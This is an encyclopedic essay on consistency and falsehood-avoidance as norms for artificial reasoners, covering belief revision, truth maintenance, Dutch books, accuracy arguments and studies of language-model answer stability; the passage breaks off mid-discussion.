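# Consistency and the avoidance of falsehood as norms for artificial reasoners

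## What the two norms ask and why learned systems make them hard

Consistency and the avoidance of falsehood are two standards by which philosophers, logicians and computer scientists judge what a reasoner believes or says. A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. The falsehood constraint requires a reasoner not to believe, or not to assert, what is false. Philosophers developed both standards for people, and the builders of early AI programs, who wrote facts and rules by hand, applied them to machines. Both are harder to apply to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because these models learn to produce text from a vast body of writing and contain no list of statements to check.

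### How the norms relate

Suppose a system holds three statements: "Canberra is Australia's capital", "Sydney is Australia's capital" and "Australia has exactly one capital". They cannot all be true, so the system is inconsistent. Any two could be true together, since some countries have two capitals, so dropping any one statement would restore consistency. If the system dropped the statement about Canberra, it would be consistent but wrong about Australia's capital. To satisfy the falsehood constraint as well, it would have to drop the statement about Sydney, the only false one.

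Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one repair to the other. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) consider the simpler case of someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not. They argue that rationality requires this person to change something, but may not specify what.

Truths are always consistent with one another, because the world makes all of them true at once. A system with no false beliefs would therefore be consistent, but a consistent system can still have false beliefs. For example, a system could believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and that Toronto is Canada's capital. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but both are false.

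Consistency is useful as a separate norm because people can test for it without knowing the facts. Someone who has never heard of Australia can see that the three statements cannot all be true, so the system has made at least one mistake, but they would need an atlas to find out where. The test is most useful when the answer can't be looked up, as with forecasts or open scientific questions. Passing it proves little, though, because a set of statements can be consistent even if all of them are false.

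Philosophers disagree about whether consistency matters beyond this use as an alarm. Daoust reports that Niko Kolodny sees no reason to be consistent as such. On Kolodny's view, the reasons that count are to gain beliefs that are true, or likely to be true on the evidence, and to avoid false ones. Hofweber and colleagues treat freedom from contradiction as a requirement of rationality itself. The disagreement has little effect when removing a contradiction also removes an error, but it matters when the system would have to give up something true to become consistent.

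The falsehood constraint draws on an older idea, held by many philosophers, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* contrasts belief with imagination on this point, since there is something wrong with believing that snow is black but nothing wrong with imagining it. The constraint adopts only the half of this standard that forbids false beliefs, and does not require true ones. There are good reasons not to require belief in every truth. Such a duty would cover endless trivia, as well as truths that nobody can believe, such as "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" when that is true.

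Even the half-standard, "believe only what is true," is hard to follow as advice. Critics point out that a reasoner must first form a view on what is true, and by then it has already kept the rule or broken it. Defenders reply that the rule guides reasoners indirectly, through further rules about evidence. This reply seems right for machines. It implies that engineers can only improve the evidence that reaches a system or reward outputs that somebody has judged to be true, since the system cannot directly follow an instruction to believe only truths.

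The constraint also has one version for belief and another for assertion, and a reasoner can satisfy one while violating the other. Some philosophers hold assertion to a stricter standard than private belief, partly because other people rely on what a speaker asserts.

### Why silence satisfies both

A system can avoid all falsehoods and contradictions by believing nothing, so any useful norm must also require it to believe or say enough that is true.

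The classic statement of the two aims comes from the American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, whose title essay dates from 1896. "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error", he wrote, calling these "two separable laws". Someone who believes a truth also escapes the corresponding falsehood, but someone who merely rejects a falsehood may still believe a different one, or nothing at all. James thought that the choice of how much weight to give each law coloured a person's whole intellectual life. His opponent was William Clifford, who in James's account would have people suspend judgement forever rather than risk believing a lie. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle so that nobody gets wounded.

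James advised waiting for the evidence when nothing forces a decision, as he thought was nearly always the case in science. But he rejected the idea that waiting carries no risk. Later epistemologists kept his two commandments. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, describes traditional theory of knowledge as judging beliefs by them and explaining justification and reliability through them.

The choice of weights decides which of two language models counts as better. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked several models a sample of short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. They sorted the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The results for four of the models, all well behind the leading systems of late 2026, were as follows:

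| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 | 50.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 3.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 97.2 |

Qwen 2.5 7B is the best of the four models and GPT-4.1 the worst by a wide margin if they are judged only by the falsehood constraint. The order reverses if they are ranked by how many true answers they gave. The models that answered few questions were also poor at selecting which ones to answer. Llama 3.1 8B got about one in five of its few answers right, against 44% for GPT-4.1.

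The same experiment includes a remedy whose value depends on how much weight a designer gives to avoiding wrong answers relative to getting correct ones. Faghih and colleagues had each model write out several rewordings of a question before answering it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, which they count as an improvement. But wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model abstained far less often, so a designer who cared much about avoiding falsehood would not use the remedy.

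### How a language model learns

A language model is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable.

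Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If most of the pages on a subject repeat a mistake, the model scores well by predicting the mistake. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) notes that pre-training raises the probability of the sentences in the training data without distinguishing between their contents, and usually without information about who wrote a sentence or when.

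Fine-tuning, the later training that changes how a pre-trained model responds, can make truth a training goal. In one common method, described by Hofweber and colleagues, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns from the ratings to score outputs automatically, and further training shifts the language model towards outputs with higher scores. Raters can reward truthfulness, but also helpfulness, brevity or elegance, so truth competes with other goals. The ratings also depend on what the raters can recognise as true. Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning matters a great deal, because a model with pre-training alone may have no beliefs at all.

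Even the more careful parts of the training text contain contradictions. Wikipedia is a standard source, and Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated how often it contradicts itself. They drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition of November 2024 and used a program built on a language model to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages. The program flagged 44 of the facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or about 3.3%, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. This rate is a minimum because the program misses some conflicts, and across the whole encyclopedia it would amount to tens of millions of facts.

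Many of the conflicts are small. One passage dates François de Bourbon-Montpensier's dukedom of Châtellerault to 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it to 1492, the year he was born. In the same team's larger collection of conflicts, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. At least one of two incompatible dates must be wrong, so a model that learns Wikipedia faithfully also learns some falsehoods. The open web has fewer editors and is presumably worse.

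Two statements can conflict without either being wrong. A 1920 newspaper correctly placed Australia's Parliament in Melbourne, and a current one would correctly place it in Canberra. A model that retains both statements but not their dates is left with a contradiction.

### Two wordings, two answers

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested whether training settles such disputes and leaves a single answer in the model. They created 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university a person attended. They continued the pre-training of four small models on these texts, and trained a second copy of each model on the same texts without the contradictory biographies.

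A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer at each one. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both twins grew steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the clean twin settled on its answer, while the conflicted twin became less certain as probability moved to rival answers. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. They also copied the internal activity of a single layer from the clean twin into the conflicted one to see whether this would switch the answer. At the best layer, the answer switched in 62% of the planted conflicts in Llama 3.2 1B, but in only about 43% of conflicts drawn from a real-world dataset. For GPT-2 XL, the figures were 21% and 14%. The largest of the four models has four billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones. It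 does show that a trained model can keep both sides of a contradiction and still have no settled answer when a question arrives.

If so, the wording of a question could affect which answer a model gives. Faghih and colleagues measured how often rewording a question changes the answer, though their test does not show that stored contradictions are the cause. They took questions from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, generated rewordings, and discarded any that two automatic checks found to have changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent. Thirteen models then answered the questions with random sampling switched off, so that chance could not explain a change of answer.

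Overall accuracy typically moved by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the majority result across wordings was only 0.1 points more accurate than the result on the original wording, yet the two received different grades on 13.9% of questions, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Across all the models and tests, up to 47% of question sets contained replies with different grades. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering did better, but they were still inconsistent.

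These figures only approximate the number of contradictions. Answers to the factual questions were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answered one wording and declined another counts as unstable even though it didn't contradict itself. Two different wrong answers get the same grade, so the difference between them is missed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts distinct answers instead and finds more than one for 15–30% of questions, on average across models. In medicine, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) finds that rewording changed 8–23% of the answers given by four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Published tests of this kind lag behind the newest models. The trend with size suggests that those models would do better, but it gives no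 reason to expect perfect stability.

### Hallucination, credence and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact, though *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also counts statements that nobody can verify. Hallucination has statistical causes as well as bad training text, and it is a different fault from self-contradiction. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) draws a similar line between outputs that depart from the facts or the input and conflicts between pieces of knowledge, whether in the prompt, in one model or in several. For example, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital however the question is worded is hallucinating consistently. If a model answers Canberra under one wording and Sydney under another, *Hallucination-R1* treats this as a sign that the model may have the fact but fail to produce it reliably.

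So far belief has meant what Joyce calls full belief, in which a person simply accepts a proposition as true. Belief in a statement can also come in degrees, called credences, which are given as numbers from 0 to 1. A system with a credence of 0.9 in Canberra and 0.1 in Sydney strongly favors Canberra but keeps a little doubt, and it is no longer obvious that it has contradicted itself. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One in five of those answers is still false, but the stated confidence accurately reflects that risk.

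There are three competing views on what to require of learned systems. The strict view forbids every contradiction and every known falsehood. The probabilistic view replaces all-or-nothing acceptance with credences, or degrees of belief, and requires them to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The tolerant view accepts some inconsistency where removing it would sacrifice too much. Their supporters disagree about four questions: whether the norms apply to what a model believes or what it states, whether a more consistent model is also more truthful, whether a model can avoid falsehood without refusing to answer, and whether anyone can check and enforce consistency in a model with billions of parameters.

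## The case for forbidding every contradiction and every known falsehood

The strict view requires a reasoner to remove any contradiction it finds among its beliefs, and not to hold or assert anything it has good reason to think false. The simplest argument against contradictions is that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true. A further argument, from logic, makes a contradiction look far more dangerous than an ordinary mistake.

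### How a contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction implies every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Suppose a system accepts p, "Canberra is Australia's capital", and also accepts not-p. Let q be any statement at all, such as "pigs can fly". The system can derive q in two steps:

1. From p, it infers "p or q". An "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is true, so "p or q" must be true if p is.
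2. From "p or q" and not-p, it infers q. At least one of the two parts is true and p is not, which leaves q.

Both steps look harmless. Someone who knows that her keys are in her coat or her bag, and finds the coat empty, uses the second step to conclude that they are in the bag. But the derivation works for any q, so the system could just as well derive "pigs cannot fly". Its conclusions are then worthless as information, because it can also derive the opposite of each one.

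Many automated theorem provers prove a statement by assuming it is false and searching for a contradiction. If the prover's stored facts already contradict one another, the search can succeed whatever the statement is. An engineer who asked such a program whether a bridge can carry a lorry might get one proof that it can and another that it can't.

Closure is the requirement to accept whatever follows logically from what one already accepts. A system that satisfies closure and accepts one contradiction accepts every statement in its language. Only one inconsistent set of beliefs therefore satisfies closure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) points out. A system that began with a contradiction about the date of a battle would end up with the same beliefs as one that began with a contradiction about the dose of a drug, so nobody could work out from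 those beliefs what needed repair.

An obvious objection is that real reasoners don't infer everything from a contradiction. People hold contradictory beliefs for years without concluding that every claim is true, and as far as anyone can tell, so do language models. One reply draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who took closure to describe the beliefs a person is committed to, not the ones they actually hold. On that reading, someone who accepts both p and not-p has no good answer to a critic who derives q from them, even if they had never considered q. This reply preserves the argument as a criticism of the reasoner but weakens it as a prediction of harm. A program that derives consequences mechanically may reach absurd conclusions, but in a system that draws only a few inferences from each belief, the harm may be limited to the original mistake and the few conclusions that rest on it.

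### Three versions of the falsehood constraint

A system could avoid every contradiction and still be wrong about most things, so the strict view also needs the falsehood constraint. Philosophers and engineers have had at least three different rules in mind:

- **The truth rule:** believe p only if p is true.
- **The evidence rule:** do not believe p against your evidence.
- **The sincerity rule:** do not assert what you internally reject.

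No system can check for itself whether it obeys the truth rule. To do so it would have to compare its beliefs with the world, but it has only its inputs and the conclusions it draws from them. It can consult an atlas about Australia's capital, but that only adds to its evidence. If the atlas misprints the capital, the system will break the truth rule without any sign that something is wrong.

A system can at least partly check whether it follows the evidence rule, because it only has to compare a belief with information it already has. To do this, it needs a record of that information and a standard for how strongly the information supports the belief. A system that trusts a misprinted atlas can pass this check and still believe something false.

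The sincerity rule is the easiest to check in principle, since what the system is about to say and what it believes are both inside the system. It is also the weakest guarantee of truth. A system that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia obeys the rule by answering "Sydney" and would break it by giving the true answer, "Canberra".

Checking statements for contradictions can't replace the sincerity rule. Consider the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", a type of example that the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Both halves can be true at once, so the sentence is consistent, yet it is absurd to assert it. A common explanation, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that asserting something commits the speaker to its truth, and the second half of the sentence withdraws that commitment. The sentence "I assume that it is raining, but it is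 false that it is raining" is not odd, because an assumption carries no such commitment. A language model that asserts something it rejects commits the same fault as Moore's speaker but leaves out the second half, so a reader may find no contradiction in its answers.

Both the evidence rule and the sincerity rule assume that someone can find out what the system believes. This is easy for a program with a list of stored statements, but it may be impossible for a language model.

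### Objections to a duty to believe the truth

Some philosophers deny that the truth rule is a real norm. Jennifer Carr's *Should You Believe the Truth?* starts with the more ambitious demand that people believe all truths and nothing else. This demand fails because some truths, such as "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining", become false once somebody believes them.

Carr finds a different problem with a revised demand that a defender might propose, that you ought to believe whatever you would believe if you knew everything. Some of those beliefs would be false now. If you knew everything, you would know tomorrow's winning lottery numbers. If you would keep them to yourself, you would correctly believe that you were strangely secretive, so the revised demand requires you to believe this now, when it is false. If you would instead tell your mother the numbers, it requires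 you to believe now that you will tell her, which is also false. If your knowledge would last only an instant, it requires you to believe now that you are about to forget nearly everything you know.

These examples don't affect the truth rule as stated above, since it forbids false beliefs and requires no true ones. Carr has two separate complaints about such a rule. First, a reasoner that obeyed it perfectly would have no false beliefs, and so would not believe that it had any. The rule therefore forbids believing "some of my beliefs are false", which is true of almost everyone and supported by excellent evidence. Carr concedes that this may be tolerable, because the statement is true only of those who have already broken the rule. The second complaint is harder to answer. Any belief risks breaking the rule, so a reasoner with no other goal should believe nothing.

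The evidence rule avoids most of these objections. Carr objects to any norm that judges beliefs by the facts, whatever information the believer had, but accepts norms that take a believer's limited evidence into account, as the evidence rule does. The rule doesn't require anyone to believe that they are secretive or about to lose their memory. It also allows a system to believe that it makes mistakes, since its past errors are evidence that it does. A system could still satisfy the rule by staying silent, but designers can add a matching duty to believe what the evidence strongly supports, which requires far less than knowing everything.

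This reply creates a difficulty for the strict view. If a system believes that at least one of its other beliefs is false, its beliefs can't all be true, which is the problem behind the preface paradox. The evidence rule and the ban on contradictions can therefore conflict.

David Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, objects on other grounds. He thinks that philosophers can state a workable truth norm, and he takes one from Daniel Whiting, that you may believe p if and only if p is true. This permits true beliefs without requiring them, and it forbids false ones. But Papineau denies that belief as such gives anyone a reason to obey this norm. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about cures because their patients' health depends on it, and a football fan wants the right fixture list to avoid missing a match. In these cases truth has moral or personal value. Where truth has no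 moral, personal or aesthetic value, Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief, for example about the number of blades of grass on a lawn.

Papineau's hardest case is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, never takes the test and believes he is healthy. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong if the truth would only distress him and make no practical difference to anybody. He compares the objection that John's belief is unjustified to calling a chess move the best one available. The description is correct, but it doesn't give a player a reason to make the move if she doesn't care about winning and her opponent would be badly upset by losing.

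This objection also applies to the evidence rule. Papineau grants that people may be unable to avoid fitting their beliefs to their evidence, because they evolved to do so. But people also can't help blinking when something flies at their eyes, and someone who could win a bet by not blinking has no duty to blink. On Papineau's argument, then, the evidence rule has only the value it gets from the purposes that true beliefs serve.

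For an artificial reasoner that answers the public's questions, this borrowed value is probably enough. Papineau considers the argument that people should avoid false beliefs because they pass them on to others, and replies that it fails for beliefs they will never share and for facts they know will never matter to anyone. A system that answers millions of questions can seldom be sure that either exception applies. But the argument bears mainly on what the system says, since a false belief that never influences an output or an action does no harm. Designers also can't rely on evolution, which Papineau credits with giving people the habit of fitting their beliefs to the evidence. If they want a learned system to do the same, they have to train or build it to do so.

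### Keeping a record of reasons

A ban on contradictions is of little use without a way to repair them. Researchers in symbolic AI, which builds programs that reason with explicit facts and rules, developed methods for this in the 1970s. The best known is the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979. It worked alongside a problem solver, a separate program that drew the inferences. Each time the problem solver reached a conclusion, the maintenance system stored the conclusion and the beliefs that led to it.

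Suppose a program that plans deliveries assumes that a shop is open because the shop's website lists hours for today. The program has a rule that if the shop is open, its lights are on, so it concludes that they are on. It also concludes that a driver can deliver a parcel at noon. A camera outside the shop then shows that the lights are off, and the program reports a contradiction.

The maintenance system traces "the lights are on" back through its records to the beliefs that support it, and finds the assumption that the shop is open. It withdraws that assumption, along with the conclusion that a driver could deliver at noon, which had no other support. If the program had a separate reason for that conclusion, such as a neighbour who had agreed to take the parcel, the conclusion would stay. Beliefs about other shops are unaffected. Simpler programs would undo their most recent decision first,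 even if it had nothing to do with the problem.

In a later paper, Doyle called such programs "reason maintenance" systems, a better name because their records show why the program believes something, not whether it is true. If the camera is faulty, the system may follow its procedure correctly and still withdraw a true belief. It also reacts only to contradictions that the problem solver has found. Two stored statements may conflict through a long chain of inferences that nobody has followed, and the computation needed to search for every such conflict rises steeply as the number of statements grows. In practice, a program of this kind resolved only the contradictions it had noticed, which is a more modest rule than the strict view's slogan suggests.

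### Choosing which belief to give up

The maintenance system in the example withdrew the belief that the shop was open. Doyle's program would make that choice because it withdrew only assumptions, meaning beliefs it had adopted for lack of evidence against them. Logic alone would have allowed two other repairs. Let p be "the shop is open" and q be "the lights are on". The program has three beliefs that can't all be true: p, "if p then q", and not-q. As with the statements about Australia's capital, dropping any one of them restores consistency. The two that remain then imply that the dropped one was false:

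| Belief to drop | Beliefs to keep | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p | if p then q; not-q | The shop is closed |
| if p then q | p; not-q | The shop is open with its lights off |
| not-q | p; if p then q | The lights are on |

Each outcome is plausible because the website may be out of date, the shop may have a power cut, or the camera may be faulty. The form of the three statements doesn't favour any one of these explanations, so the program needs some ranking of its beliefs.

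*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) sets out the most influential theory of how to make such choices. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied a similar problem in changes to legal codes, where a legislature that wants to repeal a rule must also deal with any other rules that imply it. The theory describes a reasoner by a set of statements that satisfies closure, and defines three ways to change the set. Expansion adds a statement and everything that follows from it. Contraction removes a statement. Revision adds a statement and removes whatever conflicts with it.

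To revise its beliefs, a reasoner first removes the negation of the new statement and then adds the statement. If it added the new statement first, it would briefly hold a contradiction. Because its beliefs are closed under logical consequence, it would then believe every statement in the language and could no longer tell which ones it had believed before.

In the shop example, the program starts with p and "if p then q", so closure also gives it q. To accept the camera's report of not-q, it must first remove q. Deleting q alone wouldn't work, because the other two beliefs still imply it. The theory therefore uses the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply q. Some of these keep p and some keep the rule, but none keeps both. A selection function, which represents the program's preferences, picks the best of these parts, and the program keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen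 parts share. If it prefers the parts that keep the rule, it concludes that the shop is closed. If it rates both kinds equally, it gives up both p and the rule, and no longer has a belief about whether the shop is open.

The middle course matters because both extremes are unattractive. After each conflict, a reasoner that always treated all the parts as equally good would keep only the new statement and its consequences. One that always picked a single part would end up with a definite opinion on every question its language can express. Both results hold for any belief set that satisfies closure.

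Gärdenfors later proposed making the choice by a ranking of beliefs, which he called epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the reasoner gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. General laws usually rank above single facts because they explain more. The program can use the rule about the lights again tomorrow, so it would normally keep the rule and drop the belief that the shop is open. It might decide differently if the owner had just phoned to say the shop was open.

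When a reasoner removes q, it keeps another belief r if and only if "q or r" ranks above q. For the rule about the lights, "q or (if p then q)" is logically equivalent to "if p then q", so the reasoner keeps the rule if it ranks above q. It keeps p if "p or q" ranks above q. It can't keep both, because "if p then q" and "p or q" are together equivalent to q, and the theory ranks a combined statement level with its lowest-ranking part. At least one of the two must therefore rank level with q, and the reasoner must give up the belief that depends on it.

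The theory limits what a ranking may look like but doesn't provide one. It requires that a statement never rank above something it implies, since a reasoner can't keep the first and give up the second, but it doesn't require claims from reliable websites to rank above claims from unreliable ones. A program with a bad ranking could repair every contradiction by the theory's rules and get further from the truth each time. The strict view therefore needs the evidence rule even to enforce consistency well, because evidence is the obvious basis for a ranking that favours true beliefs.

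The 1985 theory also rules out one of the three repairs in the table. It requires the reasoner to always accept the new statement, so a program that followed it could never decide that the camera was wrong. Later theories drop this requirement. In semi-revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the reasoner rejects a new statement unless it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. A system that reads the open web would need a similar rule, or it would always believe the page it read most recently.

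Later work also took account of the reasons behind beliefs, which Doyle's program had recorded from the start. The encyclopedia describes two men, Abe and Bob, who both believe that a party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, one of its members, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob's belief about Ms Smith rests on his view that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Because the two men started with the same beliefs, the 1985 theory can represent their different reasons only by giving them different selection functions.

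The theory's requirement of recovery can even bring back beliefs that have lost their only support. It requires a reasoner that removes a belief and later restores it to get back everything it lost in the removal. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, recovery would restore the beliefs in both the son and the daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either. A program with records like Doyle's would accept only that she had a child. Theories that derive beliefs from a smaller store of basic ones also avoid the problem.

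### A recent proposal

Craig Wright's preprint *Beyond Prediction* (2025) combines many of these ideas in one design for an AI system. Its abstract offers a framework and a "blueprint" for building the system but reports no experiment or working program. The paper is therefore useful as a detailed statement of what the strict view would require of a machine, but not as evidence that a machine could meet those requirements or would be more accurate if it did.

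Its central rule is that "no model component may assert what it internally contradicts", which combines the sincerity rule with a ban on contradictions. Wright thinks that current language models can't follow this rule because they have no lasting beliefs for it to govern, only probabilities for the next piece of text. His system would have a separate store of statements, each with a record of its justification, the inferences that produced it and its later changes, much as in Doyle's program. Wright would also anchor these records in a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, so that outsiders could audit them. Outsiders could use the ledger to confirm that nobody had changed a justification afterwards, but not to judge whether the justification was sound.

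When the system finds a contradiction, it must remove it by the methods of the 1985 theory. Wright treats a failure to do so as a design fault serious enough to require an overhaul or a shutdown, mainly because of explosion. In his abstract, he also rejects paraconsistent logic, a family of logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. But in the body of the paper, he allows the system to contain some contradictions without resolving them. It may store both a statement and its opposite if it marks them as belonging to a paraconsistent framework and keeps them out of ordinary deduction. Wright also considers using such a logic for contradictions that arise when a system makes predictions about itself.

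Wright also uses "truth" in a special sense, calling a statement internally true if the system can derive it within its own logic. A valid derivation from a false premise can produce a false conclusion, so a system with a misprinted atlas could hold "Sydney is Australia's capital" as an internal truth, with a complete record of its reasons. Wright does require outside evidence or proof for beliefs, and wants the system to recheck any that lack it for too long. This repeats the evidence rule, so the system can still be no more accurate than its evidence.

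Most evidence falls short of proof, so Wright sets explicit probability thresholds for acceptance. He discusses thresholds of 50%, 95% and 99%, which would separate four grades of belief: rejected, uncertain, provisional and committed. With those figures, the system would hold a statement provisionally at 97% and commit to it at 99%. Different uses could call for different thresholds, and he considers 95% suitable where a false belief would be dangerous.

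Wright describes the lowest threshold as accepting whatever is more likely than not, but his formula also accepts a statement whose probability is exactly 50%. For a fair coin, it would accept both "heads" and "not heads". Any higher threshold prevents this, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100% and can't both be above half. But a higher threshold doesn't prevent contradictions among larger groups of statements. As the lottery paradox shows, each statement in a group can pass a 99% threshold even though they can't all be true. Wright's system would then have to give up a belief that had met its standard of evidence.

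## The case for coherent degrees of belief

The problem in Wright's system arises when it turns a probability of 99% into outright acceptance. On the probabilistic view, a fallible reasoner should skip that step and keep the 99%. It can then give a high credence to each of many statements and still expect one of them to be false, without contradicting itself. The view requires coherence instead of consistency, and replaces the ban on false beliefs with a penalty that grows with the reasoner's confidence in the falsehood.

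For credences to be coherent, a statement that is certain to be true must get a credence of 1, and if two statements can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences in p and not-p add up to 1, and that no statement gets a higher credence than anything it implies.

The usual penalty is the square of the difference between the credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For a false statement, a credence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81, a credence of 0.6 receives 0.36, and a credence of 0.1 receives 0.01. Forecasters call the average of these penalties over many predictions the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

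The penalty alone doesn't explain why credences should follow the rules of probability. Philosophers have given two main arguments that they should, one about bets and one about accuracy.

### The betting argument

In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey described the idea of treating a credence as a price, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in 1937. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in the statement should be willing to buy the ticket for up to 0.6, or to sell it for 0.6 or more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls this the fair-price assumption. Now suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, and exactly one of them will happen. It will pay 1.1 for the two tickets and get back exactly 1, so it loses 0.1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees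 such a loss is called a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, constructed Dutch books against the forecasts of real models. In one particularly incoherent case, they asked a model about a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation and 0.3833 to a rise of less than one. When they asked about the two ranges combined, it gave 0.8167, although the separate figures add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can profit from the gap in two steps:

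1. Buy one third of a ticket on each of the separate ranges, for 0.2611 in total.
2. Sell one third of a ticket on the combined range, for 0.2722.

The bettor is now about 0.011 ahead and keeps that profit wherever the return lands. If it lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one of the purchases and pays out a third on the sale. If it lands anywhere else, none of the bets pays out. Andrews and Sarkar use thirds because they cap the total stake at one unit, which makes the profits from different sets of bets comparable.

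De Finetti's theorem generalises the example. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a set of credences is safe from every Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits all of them. Both directions matter, because if coherent reasoners could also face a guaranteed loss, avoiding one would be no reason to become coherent.

Critics reply that nobody has to bet. A language model has no money to lose, and a person who suspects a trap can walk away. Defenders answer that the bets only expose a fault that exists without them. A ticket on the combined range pays the same as a pair of tickets on the separate ranges, yet the model valued one at 0.8167 and the other at 0.7833. The fault can also have practical consequences. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes automated systems that act whenever a model's probability passes a threshold. Suppose a model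 answers 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim, but 0.6 when asked whether the evidence fails to support the claim. Whether the system acts can then depend on which question the programmer wrote.

The assumption of a single fair price is easier to attack. A reasoner who knows little about a share might buy a ticket at 0.3 and sell one at 0.5, but refuse to do either at 0.4. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, restates Peter Walley's result that such a reasoner is safe from a certain loss if and only if some coherent set of credences fits between its buying and selling prices. A cautious reasoner may therefore state ranges instead of exact numbers, but the laws of probability still limit which ranges it can state together.

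The argument also assumes that an agent who would accept each bet alone would accept all of them together. That is doubtful for someone who could afford one loss but not two, although small stakes avoid this problem. Critics add that, even with small stakes, the assumption is very close to the conclusion, since valuing a pair of bets at the sum of their separate values is much like adding the credences.

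Full coherence is also impossible for any real reasoner, because it requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including theorems nobody has proved. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a set of credences for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. He responds by limiting the bettor, since a program can quickly check every Dutch book that involves only two or three statements. Coherence then comes in degrees, which depend on how complicated the bets must be to guarantee a win and on how large that win can be.

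### The accuracy argument

Losing money is a practical fault, and a reasoner might care only about the truth. Joyce argued in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) that incoherent credences are a fault even for such a reasoner. For suitable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however things turn out.

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p. If p is true, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.34. If p is false, the total is 0.74. The table compares this pair with three coherent ones:

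| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Squared error if p is true | Squared error if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The pair 0.6 and 0.4 does better than the incoherent pair whether p is true or false, so the reasoner can know that switching would be an improvement without knowing anything about p.

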